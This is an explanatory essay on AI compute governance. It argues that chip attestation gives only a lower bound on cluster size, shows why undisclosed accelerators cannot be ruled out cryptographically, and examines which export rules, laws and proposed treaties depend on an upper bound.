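# Undisclosed accelerators and the upper bound on the size of an AI cluster

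## What does attestation say about the size of a cluster?

Developers train large AI models on clusters, which are networked sets of specialized chips that work together on one computation. A model's capability depends heavily on how much computation goes into it, so some laws and several proposed international agreements impose duties or limits based on the amount of computing power. Applying such a rule requires finding out how big a cluster is, and the party that wants to know is often a regulator or a foreign government with no control over the machines.

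Remote attestation lets a chip prove over a network which device it is and what software it runs. An outside party can count the chips that do this to establish a minimum size for the cluster. Checking compliance with a size limit requires a maximum, which attestation alone doesn't establish because the operator could connect more chips without disclosing them.

The prover is the party that operates the cluster and makes claims about it, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims.

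### The parts of a cluster

Accelerators are chips built to do the arithmetic for AI training and inference (running a finished model). Most are GPUs, which were originally designed for graphics, and NVIDIA's H100 is the usual reference point. An accelerator depends on a host, an ordinary central processor (CPU) in the same server, which starts programs and sends data to the accelerator over a general-purpose connection called PCIe.

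During training, the accelerators also exchange data with each other constantly, over much faster links. On NVIDIA's hardware these links are NVLink, and switch chips called NVSwitches route data between them. A typical H100 server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. In the newer Vera Rubin design, the unit is a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Network cards connect each server or rack to the wider cluster network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet and lets hundreds of racks share a job. Other cables connect the building to engineers, users and other data centers. One planned site that NVIDIA describes has 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough for about 380 of those racks.

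None of these components has information about the whole cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a host CPU can list the devices on its own PCIe and network interfaces but may lack any information about the cluster's overall layout. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Cluster management software does have information about the overall layout, but the operator runs it, and O'Gara and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could mandate this software without creating easy ways to tamper with it.

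### One attestation, step by step

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes the general procedure. Each device has a unique pair of keys built in, and its vendor issues a certificate for them. The device signs statements about itself with the private key, which it keeps secret. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, then compares the statements with a policy and passes or fails the device.

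NVIDIA publishes only some of the details of how attestation works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its software. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into fuses on the chip. Each time the GPU starts up, it combines that key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.

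The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. The bottom certificate is for the attestation key and is signed with the chip's identity key. The identity key has its own certificate, and so on up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one, and it checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

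The verifier then challenges the GPU by sending a nonce, a random number used once, which the GPU must include in its answer. Without the nonce, a prover could record one good report and replay it for years. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. The verifier fetches reference values for the relevant driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

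NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs, confidential computing, works only together with a similar mode on the host CPU. Each mode creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the operator's own software cannot read or alter. A remote verifier therefore usually checks signed reports from both the GPU and the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this process for Intel processors. Intel offers a service that checks both reports and returns one combined token, relying on NVIDIA to check the GPU's report.

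According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the attestation result for each GPU includes its hardware model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot and debugging were on, and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. One optional entry concerns other devices and lists the GPU's physical interfaces to NVSwitches. No entry gives the number of machines on the network or the amount of work done. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that a privileged host can reset or forge the counters it does have.

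Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who obtains a device's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid attestation reports without a real chip. Such reports would inflate the count of attested chips, so even the minimum that attestation provides depends on how well the manufacturer guards its signing keys.

### Many chips in one report

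Researchers worked on attestation for large groups of devices before AI clusters became a governance concern. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) calls this collective attestation and traces it to SEDA, a scheme designed for networks of small embedded devices. The devices share the work of checking. They form a spanning tree, a branching structure that reaches each device once, and pass results up the branches to the verifier as one report. Later schemes compress many signatures into one, work on networks whose connections keep changing, or check for signs of physical tampering.

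The tree consists of devices that take part in the protocol. The verifier can use it to notice that an enrolled device has gone silent, but not to detect a device that nobody enrolled.

NVIDIA opened its remote attestation service in July 2023 for the H100. NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service's version history, records the addition of multi-GPU requests in August 2024 and of the Blackwell generation in January 2025. For a multi-GPU request, the service returns one overall result and a separate token for each device, in the order of the evidence list submitted with the request. The overall result therefore covers only the devices on the requester's list.

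NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a complete run on one server. The tool counts eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, generates a nonce, collects evidence from the GPUs and attests them, then does the same for the switches with a new nonce. Finally, it runs a topology check, which NVIDIA describes as confirming that the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration. This check is the closest thing in current products to a test for devices that should not be there, but it covers only the inside of one server. The stages in the printed result cover GPUs and NVSwitches, but not the network cards that connect the server to the rest of the data center.

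The protected unit has grown since the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVLink traffic between GPUs was unprotected on that chip. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the entire Vera Rubin rack. Attestation also covers some networking equipment, since NVIDIA documents how to retrieve signed measurements from components in a switch tray. But a signed measurement of a switch's firmware doesn't show what is plugged into the switch.

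Attestation is also less widely available in practice than the product pages suggest. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no access to vendor attestation. Alpay and Alpay instead identify the hardware by timing how long its cores take to reach different regions of memory. This method works without a vendor key, but it yields information only about the chip on which the tenant's program runs.

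For a whole cluster, a verifier would collect hundreds or thousands of these results, check that no identifier appears twice, and add them up.

### Lower bound and upper bound

Let A be the set of chips that have attested, and T the set of chips that actually take part in the computation. If all goes well, attestation shows that every chip in A is also in T:

A ⊆ T, and so |A| ≤ |T|.

(The bars stand for the number of chips in a set.) Strictly speaking, even this takes an extra step, because a chip can attest and then sit idle. To count the chip toward a particular training run, the verifier must also rely on the attested software to do its share of the job, or to record accurately that it did.

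The number of attested chips, |A|, is a lower bound on the size of the cluster, |T|. A rule that caps the cluster at L chips requires |T| ≤ L, and no value of |A| implies that. The verifier also needs the reverse inclusion, T ⊆ A, which means that every chip that takes part has attested. Together with A ⊆ T, this makes the two sets equal, so the verifier can find the size of the cluster by counting the attested chips.

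A declaration can be correct without being complete, just as a tax return can be correct in every line and still omit a bank account. If the prover's declaration lists the chips in A, it is correct when the listed chips are present as described, and complete when it leaves none out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It then divides undeclared uses into those at known data centers whose use the operator has not fully accounted for, and those at hidden data centers or on dispersed collections of chips. An undisclosed accelerator feeding results into a declared training run partly fits both categories, because the job is known but the chip is not.

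Commercial attestation provides correctness because its customers need it. A customer who rents a machine for sensitive work wants to know that it is genuine and is the one the provider promised, but does not care how many other machines the provider owns. A treaty inspector has nearly the opposite concern, which these products were not designed to address.

Completeness can come in degrees, which is fortunate, since a verifier will rarely get it in full. Gloria Z defines it as an upper bound on the computing resources that the declarations do not account for. Suppose that some other source of evidence limits the undisclosed chips to at most u. Then

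|T| ≤ |A| + u,

and the verifier has an upper bound after all, as loose or as tight as u. Cryptography alone cannot supply u, but other evidence might; physical inspection combined with continuous monitoring is the method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names for confirming the number and type of chips in a data center.

### An illustrative site

Rules state computing power in several units, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the main ones. FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total arithmetic in a run, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, is also a rate, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The Vanguard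 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with roughly 750 H100s, which implies that an H100 is also rated at about 16,000. Analysts often use H100-equivalents instead, meaning the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

Now take an imaginary site whose operator attests 30,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, so 30,000 H100-equivalents or 480 million TPP. It trains one model for 90 days. Real training never keeps chips at their peak rate, so assume that they average 40% of it. Each accelerator then does

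10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 s/day ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP,

and all of them together do 9.3 × 10^25.

Suppose a rule applies from 10^26 FLOP, the figure above which the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model. The attested chips alone would leave the run 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP below that threshold. About 2,150 more accelerators of the same type, working at the same pace for the same 90 days, would make up the difference. That is 7% of the attested number, enough to fill 30 of the 72-GPU racks. All 30,000 reports could therefore be genuine, and the declared total could still be below the threshold when the actual total had reached it.

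The attested chips could also cross 10^26 FLOP without any hidden chips, if they ran six and a half days longer or averaged 43% of peak instead of the declared 40%. Gloria Z gives a comparable calculation for concealed work on known chips. In a data center of 10,000 GPUs at 10^15 FLOP/s each, 1% of the capacity reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. In these cases the verifier at least knows which chips to examine.

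The closer the declared run comes to the limit, the smaller u has to be. If the same operator had attested only 10,000 accelerators, it would need more than 22,000 undisclosed ones to reach 10^26. That is over twice its declared cluster, and a crude check might well rule it out. With 32,000 attested accelerators, it would need only about 150 undisclosed ones, or 19 eight-GPU servers.

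## Why can no cryptographic protocol prove that other chips are absent?

The missing number is u, a limit on the chips that the operator has not disclosed. Cryptographic protocols can prove some things at a distance, including that a device has wiped its own memory. The argument that no protocol can supply u is reconstructed from results on related problems and is not a published theorem about AI clusters.

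### Two clusters, one transcript

Take the imaginary site with 30,000 attested accelerators and picture two versions of it. In one, the 30,000 are all there is. In the other, the operator has connected 2,150 undisclosed accelerators, which do part of the training. The verifier may send any challenges it likes and run any test on the replies. The argument has three premises:

1. The verifier learns about the cluster only from the messages it receives, including their arrival times.
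2. An undisclosed chip need not send the verifier anything.
3. The governed chips can send the same messages whether or not the undisclosed chip is there.

If all of this holds, the operator of the larger cluster can give the verifier exactly the record, or transcript, that the smaller cluster would have produced. Every test the verifier can run is a calculation on this transcript, so it gives the same result for both clusters.

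Random challenges don't help. They make the transcript random too, but with the same probabilities in both versions, so

P(pass | 30,000 chips) = P(pass | 32,150 chips).

A protocol that passes 99% of honest operators therefore also passes 99% of dishonest operators who use this strategy. A verifier who initially puts the chance of hidden chips at 10% should still put it at 10% after the cluster passes. Longer keys and stronger signatures make no difference, because the operator doesn't need to break a cipher or steal a key.

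The premises assume a careful operator. A careless one might let the hidden chips congest a shared network and delay the governed chips' replies, which the verifier could notice. But a protocol that detects hidden chips only when the operator is careless doesn't provide an upper bound on the cluster's size.

Gloria Z describes a similar problem inside a single machine. An auditor can check the attestation report of one protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares its hardware with others) while the host's software can start a second one that runs a different model without monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, so the report on the first contains nothing about the second. Gloria Z lists a tight bound on unknown computing power among the problems that have "no settled design".

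Protocol designers sometimes explicitly exclude undeclared chips from the problem they try to solve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but treats preventing undeclared computing resources as fully out of scope.

### What it would take to deny a premise

To get information from anything other than messages, the verifier needs physical evidence, such as an inspection of the building or a record of its electricity use. This evidence also has limits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power record cannot rule out.

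A hidden chip can stay silent unless it was built to stop working when it fails to report. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a mechanism of this kind, offline licensing. A chip would run only with a license, a cryptographic key from a regulator that expires after a set amount of computation. The owner would have to keep requesting new licenses, which would make a hidden chip hard to use for long. But chips without the mechanism, such as older ones or those from manufacturers outside the scheme, need no license. To rely on licensing, the verifier would have to know that the operator has no such chips, which is the kind of claim it set out to check.

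The premise that the governed chips can send the same messages whether or not other chips are present depends most on engineering, because designers choose what a chip reports and which partners it accepts. The premise would be false if the chips were built to exchange data only with known partners. The chips would authenticate each other cryptographically, but the guarantee would also depend on the operator being unable to tamper with them or route data around the check.

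### One posing as many, and many posing as fewer

A well-known result in computer security, from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), concerns nearly the reverse problem. The paper studies peer-to-peer systems, which spread storage or computation over many strangers' computers. These systems keep several copies of the same data or repeat the same task on several machines, which protects them only if the machines really are separate. But a participant with no physical knowledge of the others deals only with identities, and one computer can present many of them.

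According to Douceur, without a trusted authority, two computers can directly show that they are distinct only by performing a task that one computer could not. A participant could therefore demand quick replies from everyone, ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or set each one a computational puzzle with a time limit.

Four lemmas show how little these tests achieve. A computer with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If the tests happen one after another, it can pass as any number by reusing the same resources. The other two lemmas concern identities that vouch for each other. A large enough group of dishonest computers can vouch for unlimited false identities. Unless all honest participants run their tests at the same time, even one weak computer can gain several identities. Douceur concludes that without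 a central authority, the tests work only under conditions that are unrealistic in a large system.

For AI chips, the manufacturer can act as that authority. One of Douceur's examples is a platform that ties machines to cryptographic keys embedded in their hardware, much as NVIDIA does with its GPUs. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, such an authority must ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for this. A chip manufacturer can do it by burning one key into each chip. As long as the keys stay secret, this prevents one chip from passing as several, but nothing forces a chip to use its key.

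A cluster operator trying to evade a limit wants to make many chips look like fewer. Under Douceur's test, the operator could prove that it has no more than 30,000 chips only by performing a task that 30,000 chips can do and 30,001 cannot. No such computational task exists, because the larger cluster can leave one chip idle and do whatever the smaller one does. Resource tests put at least some limit on a Sybil attack when everyone's resources are similar, but they don't limit how many chips an operator can conceal.

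### Proof of work and busy chips

Proof of work is the best-known resource test. The verifier sends a random value and asks for an input that gives a hash below some target when combined with that value. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the prover has to try inputs until one works. If a fraction p of inputs work, the prover needs 1/p attempts on average, while the verifier can check the answer with a single hash.

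Suppose each puzzle takes 10^16 attempts on average, and the operator solves them in an average of 10 seconds over many rounds. Its hardware must then be making about 10^15 attempts per second. This rate is a minimum for its total capacity, because the operator can assign as few chips to the puzzles as it likes. Similarly, failing to lift 150 kg doesn't prove that a person can't lift it, because they may be holding back.

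The GPU tests of Monfared and colleagues are one-sided in this way. The verifier sends freshly randomized tasks, averages the response times, and accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the GPU works at or above a set rate. A slow answer may mean that the GPU is busy with something else or that another machine is doing the task, while a fast answer is consistent with any number of additional GPUs.

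The minimum that the verifier learns depends on the task. Monfared and colleagues use large matrix multiplications to exercise the parts of a GPU that do most of the computation in AI training. Their memory test uses response times to check that data is in the GPU's own fast memory. They also use verifiable delay functions, calculations whose steps must run one after another, so the time to finish one does not depend on how many chips the prover has.

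The verifier could also keep the governed chips busy with puzzles, leaving them little capacity for secret work. This puts an upper bound only on those chips' spare capacity. An undisclosed chip in the next rack can continue training, and may even be able to solve the puzzles for a governed chip. Monfared and colleagues consider their matrix task difficult to pass on to CPUs, small GPUs or remote clouds, but they do not list an identical GPU a few meters away. They present their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not as proofs.

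Constant testing is also impractical, because a chip that spends all its time on puzzles can't do the work its owner bought it for. A verifier would have to test at random moments and accept more uncertainty about what happens in between.

### Lists and roll calls

A non-membership proof shows that an item is absent from a particular list. The operator sorts the identifiers of its declared chips and publishes a single hash that commits it to the whole list. To prove that chip 5017 is not on the list, the operator reveals entries 5016 and 5019 and proves that they are next to each other. For a list of 30,000 entries arranged as a hash tree, each of the two entries comes with about 15 hashes, so the verifier can check the proof without seeing the other 29,998 entries.

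A non-membership proof shows that a chip is absent from a list, but the chip could still be in the building. An operator that has secretly installed chip 5017 can produce a valid proof that the chip is not on its declared list. The technique is useful when the list itself is authoritative, for example to show that a chip is not on a manufacturer's list of revoked devices.

Absence detection is a technique from collective attestation. To open a device and extract its key, an attacker usually has to take it offline for a while. In some schemes, devices therefore exchange regular signals called heartbeats, and the verifier treats a missing heartbeat as a sign that the device may have been tampered with.

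Like the spanning tree, this covers only enrolled devices. It can show that an enrolled device is missing, but it can't help count unenrolled chips that don't respond.

### Devices that get outside help

Researchers working on small embedded devices faced the problem of hidden helpers long before it mattered for AI clusters. Cheap sensors often have no protected key, so the verifier has to infer from a device's behavior whether it contains malicious code. In SWATT, an early scheme of this kind, the device calculates a checksum over its memory in an unpredictable order. Malware would have to redirect some memory reads to hide itself, which should noticeably delay the answer.

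That reasoning fails if another device can help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that an attacker could calculate the answer on a separate device and return it in time. Software-based attestation therefore relied on the assumption that the prover communicates only with the verifier.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) states this assumption openly and cites eight earlier works that share it. Its own method is the closest candidate for a real proof of absence, because it aims to show that a device's writable memory retains none of its earlier contents.

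In the simplest version, the device has n bits of writable memory. The verifier sends n random bits, and the device stores them and then sends them back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the bits fill the memory. If malware keeps 100 bits of its own, the device can hold at most n − 100 of the random bits and has to guess the other 100. The chance of guessing them all is 2^−100, less than one in 10^30. Once the device has passed, the verifier sends it fresh code.

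So cryptography can support an upper bound when the verifier knows the device's total capacity. The verifier makes the device prove that it is using all of that capacity, and concludes that none is left over. This conclusion holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, but only if the device has exactly n bits of writable memory and cannot store data elsewhere. A helper that holds the 100 missing bits and sends them back on request defeats the procedure.

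Perito and Tsudik also assume that the attacker cannot modify the hardware, and they note in a footnote that software attestation is in general impossible without this assumption. Both assumptions may be reasonable for a malware infection, which is what they had in mind. But a cluster operator owns the hardware and can add memory or chips.

Researchers first tried to enforce isolation physically: the verifier could jam the signals of nearby devices or put the prover in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based erasure protocol up to 2019 assumed isolation. Trujillo-Rasua objected in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands. He then asked whether a protocol could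 work without isolation.

Trujillo-Rasua's first theorem is that no protocol can prove a device has erased its memory if a helper can be right next to the device. The proof closely resembles the argument about the two clusters. It starts with any run of any protocol in which the verifier concludes that device b has erased its memory, and adds a dishonest device c at the same location, which took no part in the original run. At the start, b gives c its secret key, and from then on c sends and receives every message that b did in the original. Trujillo-Rasua shows, one message at a time, that the rules of the protocol also allow this second run. The verifier's part is unchanged, so it reaches the same conclusion, although b has only handed over its key and may have erased nothing.

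The theorem concerns memory erasure, so it doesn't directly prove anything about counting chips. In his construction, the helper answers in place of the known device. A cluster with an undisclosed accelerator is a simpler case because the genuine, governed chips can keep answering the verifier, so the operator doesn't need to transfer a key.

### Limits on distance

Trujillo-Rasua also shows that an erasure protocol can work, within the same formal model, if every helper is far enough away. The method is distance bounding. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge and measures the time Δt until the answer arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the responder's distance d satisfies

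d ≤ c × Δt / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the return trip. An answer after one microsecond puts the responder within 150 meters, and an answer after ten milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometers. Any delay inside the responder makes it look farther away than it is.

Bursuc and colleagues later found a gap in this protocol. An attacker can discard stored data that future challenges can no longer reach. The formal model did not capture this attack because it didn't track how much memory the attacker was using. The flaw affects the claim that distance is enough for this protocol, but not the theorem about a helper next to the device.

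Their three replacement protocols combine distance bounding with filling the memory. In the simplest one, the device stores random data, and the verifier then asks for randomly chosen blocks in a series of quick, timed rounds. A distant helper can't supply a missing block before the deadline. In another version, the verifier saves bandwidth by sending only a short seed, which the device uses to calculate and store data that would take too long to recalculate during a round. Bursuc and colleagues prove that these protocols are secure as long as communication with the helper is slow enough. The protocols also need some outside way to identify the device, such as visual inspection.

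Protocols that rely on slow communication are poorly suited to AI clusters, whose builders spend heavily to move data quickly between chips. A circle with a radius of 150 meters can also contain an entire data hall. A tighter time limit could shrink the circle, but the bound would still apply only to the device that answers, so a hidden chip that never helps with the answers can be at any distance.

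The same timing method is better suited to locating a governed chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe how servers in known places could each time a chip's signed replies and combine the results to estimate its location. Internet routes and congestion make the estimate less precise. It could still help show that an exported chip has not left the country its owner named, but it would give no information about other nearby chips.

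### Accounting for every operation

A verifier might check the computation itself instead of counting chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention a proposal for training transcripts, in which the developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals during training. A verifier with access to the snapshots and the training data can repeat parts of the run on machines it trusts and check that each snapshot follows from the one before.

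A full record of this kind lets the verifier calculate how many operations lead from the first snapshot to the last, whichever chips performed them. If 2,150 hidden accelerators did part of the declared run, the total would include their work. But the total covers only the recorded run. The hidden accelerators could train a second model that the operator never declares, or generate training data for the first. The record would contain that data but wouldn't show how much computation was used to produce it.

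*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, a way to address undeclared work. A developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some FLOP threshold provides verifiable records of every workload in its data centers. The records show that none of the workloads contributed to such a model and that together they use up the data centers' total capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that analog sensors, such as power meters, could help estimate the total that the declared workloads should add up to.

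The reasoning is the same as in a proof of secure erasure, with computing time in place of memory. If the declared chips can do C operations in a given period and the records account for W of them, those chips can have done at most C − W operations in secret. Undisclosed chips with a capacity of U raise the maximum to

C − W + U.

Suppose the records from the imaginary site account for 98% of what its 30,000 accelerators could have done. The remaining 2% is equivalent to 600 accelerators working full time. If the operator also has the 2,150 undisclosed accelerators, the true unexplained capacity is equivalent to 2,750 accelerators. Better records can bring the 600 down toward zero, but they can't reduce the 2,150.

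## Which rules on AI compute need an upper bound on cluster size?

Whether 2,150 undisclosed accelerators matter depends on the rule. They make no difference if a company only has to serve its customers the model it advertises, but if it has to keep every training run below a threshold, it may use them to exceed that threshold.

### Positive and negative claims

Each rule requires the verifier to check a claim, which can be positive or negative. A positive claim stays true if a chip is added to the cluster, as with "this model ran on these chips", "this chip is in this country" and "the operator used at least this much computing power". An added chip could make a negative claim false, such as "no training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP", "the cluster has no more than 16 accelerators" or "the operator has declared every use of its chips".

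A is the set of attested chips, and T is the set of participating chips. A positive claim stays true as the set grows, so it requires only that every attested chip participated (A ⊆ T). A negative claim can hold for A and fail for T, so it also requires that every participating chip was attested (T ⊆ A), or at least a limit u on the number of unattested participating chips.

Baker and colleagues work out which checks different rules require. They start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking that a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. Under their full scheme, a verifier checks that the operator has described its declared uses accurately and that those uses comply with the rule. The verifier also looks for undeclared uses, both at known data centers and in clusters missing from the declarations.

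A positive rule needs only the check on accuracy. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI companies must run the model they claim to run and not a cheaper one. A cap on the computing power that a company or country owns needs only the check for missing clusters. The verifier can ignore how the chips are used, because owning too many breaks the rule regardless. This makes a cap simple to state, but attestation can't provide the check it needs.

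A ban on certain kinds of AI development requires more work from the verifier, but it doesn't have to know in detail what chips do when they aren't developing AI. Cloud providers could classify their customers' workloads, or some chips could come locked into small groups that are impractical for training. The verifier could then examine only the remaining computing power. Both methods divide up a known total, so neither covers chips that the operator left out of that total.

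Some rules sound positive but include a negative claim. One rule that Baker and colleagues list would make a developer share access to its best-performing model. A verifier can confirm that foreign users get the model the developer named. To confirm that this model is the best one, the verifier has to rule out a better model trained on undeclared chips. A duty to disclose all frontier models has the same problem, because the verifier has to confirm that none is missing.

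Negative claims are easier to check when someone other than the operator has a complete list of the chips. Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 chips to a foreign company and wants to know that none of them has left the country. It can use its sales records to check each chip, and if all 10,000 are still in the country, then none has left. This assumes that the location checks are reliable, and it doesn't cover chips the company bought from another seller.

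### The US rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls chip exports, released a rule in November 2026 that depends on a negative claim. US rules already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. According to BIS (2026), the new rule should stop them from getting around the restrictions this way.

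BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both give that date as 19 November. Earlier press reports could give only an expected start date.

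Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides on applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products.

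The rule limits the computing power that a site provides to covered customers, not the size of the data center. The imaginary site has 30,000 attested accelerators with a combined 480 million TPP, 40 times the threshold, but it could still serve a Chinese company without crossing the threshold if it kept that company's share to 750 chips. A verifier would therefore need an upper bound on the computing power provided to covered customers, and the most obvious source of extra computing power for them is the other 29,250 declared chips. An upper bound on the whole cluster would be enough to show compliance only at a site with 750 chips or fewer.

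Undisclosed chips matter most when an operator declares an amount just below the threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator that reports a covered customer using 700 H100s, for example, has declared 11.2 million TPP. Another 51 undisclosed H100s, which would fit in seven eight-GPU servers, would put the customer over the threshold.

An undisclosed connection between sites could also change the result. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two data centers that each provide 400 H100s to the same covered customer are each below the threshold, at 6.4 million TPP, but if they are linked, their combined 12.8 million is above it. An inspector who counted every chip correctly at both sites could still reach the wrong conclusion by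 missing the link. Morrison Foerster call the threshold and the method of adding up computing power across sites key issues for companies to consider commenting on.

The limit also applies after export. A data center that later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies needs a license, even if nobody planned this when the chips were shipped. Data centers already over the limit when the rule took effect had 90 days to get a license or face restrictions on future exports.

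The evidence for all this is mostly paperwork about customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve this warning sign before shipping. These records are more likely to reveal that a customer has a Chinese parent company than that an operator has given a known customer 51 more chips than it reported.

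Some host countries may collect more useful data. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Such disclosures could matter because BIS's authority over foreign data centers is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

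### Limits that a government can count for itself

Other US rules have limited something that the government or the seller already records. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have given many countries an allocation of TPP. According to BIS, any TPP it approved in a license application would have counted against the host country's allocation. Because BIS issues the licenses, it would have had a complete list of them. Their total TPP would have been an upper bound on licensed exports, though not on smuggled chips or chips from elsewhere.

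Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter could qualify for a license only if its shipments of a product to China and Macau were at most 50% of its shipments of that product for use in the United States. The exporter can calculate this percentage from its own accounts, and the result doesn't depend on how buyers connect the chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule also included a limit that would have been harder to check. Guidance from BIS describes a limit of 25% on the share of its AI computing power that an approved company could install outside a list of trusted countries. Suppose a company declared 100,000 H100-equivalents, with 24,000 of them outside those countries. If it had x undisclosed chips there too, its true share would be

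(24,000 + x) / (100,000 + x).

This exceeds 25% once x is above 1,333. That threshold is higher than the 1,000 calculated from the declared figures, because hidden chips increase both the company's total and the part that the rule limits.

### Training thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26. In all three laws, the threshold only determines which duties apply, and no model is banned for exceeding it.

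All three rely on developers to calculate and report their own totals, with penalties for violations. The Commission can demand documents and fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and its law protects certain employees who report serious risks or violations.

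A developer that sends no notification is in effect making a negative claim, that its model stayed below the threshold. An upper bound on cluster size would help a verifier check that claim, but the verifier would also need a limit on how long the run lasted. At the imaginary site, where chips are assumed to average 40% of their peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a run needs about 3,200 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, 1,600 in 180 days, or 800 in a year. If the verifier can't check the chips' average rate, it has to assume that they ran at their peak rate, and about 1,300 chips would then be enough in 90 days.

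If a law concerns a particular model, a full record of its training run could replace the upper bound on chips, except that it wouldn't cover work done outside the record. But a record of one model's training can't prove that the developer has no other model above the threshold.

### Proposed caps and pauses

Several proposed international agreements have much stricter limits and would prohibit large training runs altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Groups of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents would be legal only in monitored facilities.

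A 90-day training run at 40% of peak throughput needs only about 320 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require 1,300 chips under the same assumptions.

The 16-chip limit offers good protection against a single small cluster breaking the ban. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak rate would take nearly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 21 such clusters could do it in 90 days if their operators could make them work together on one run.

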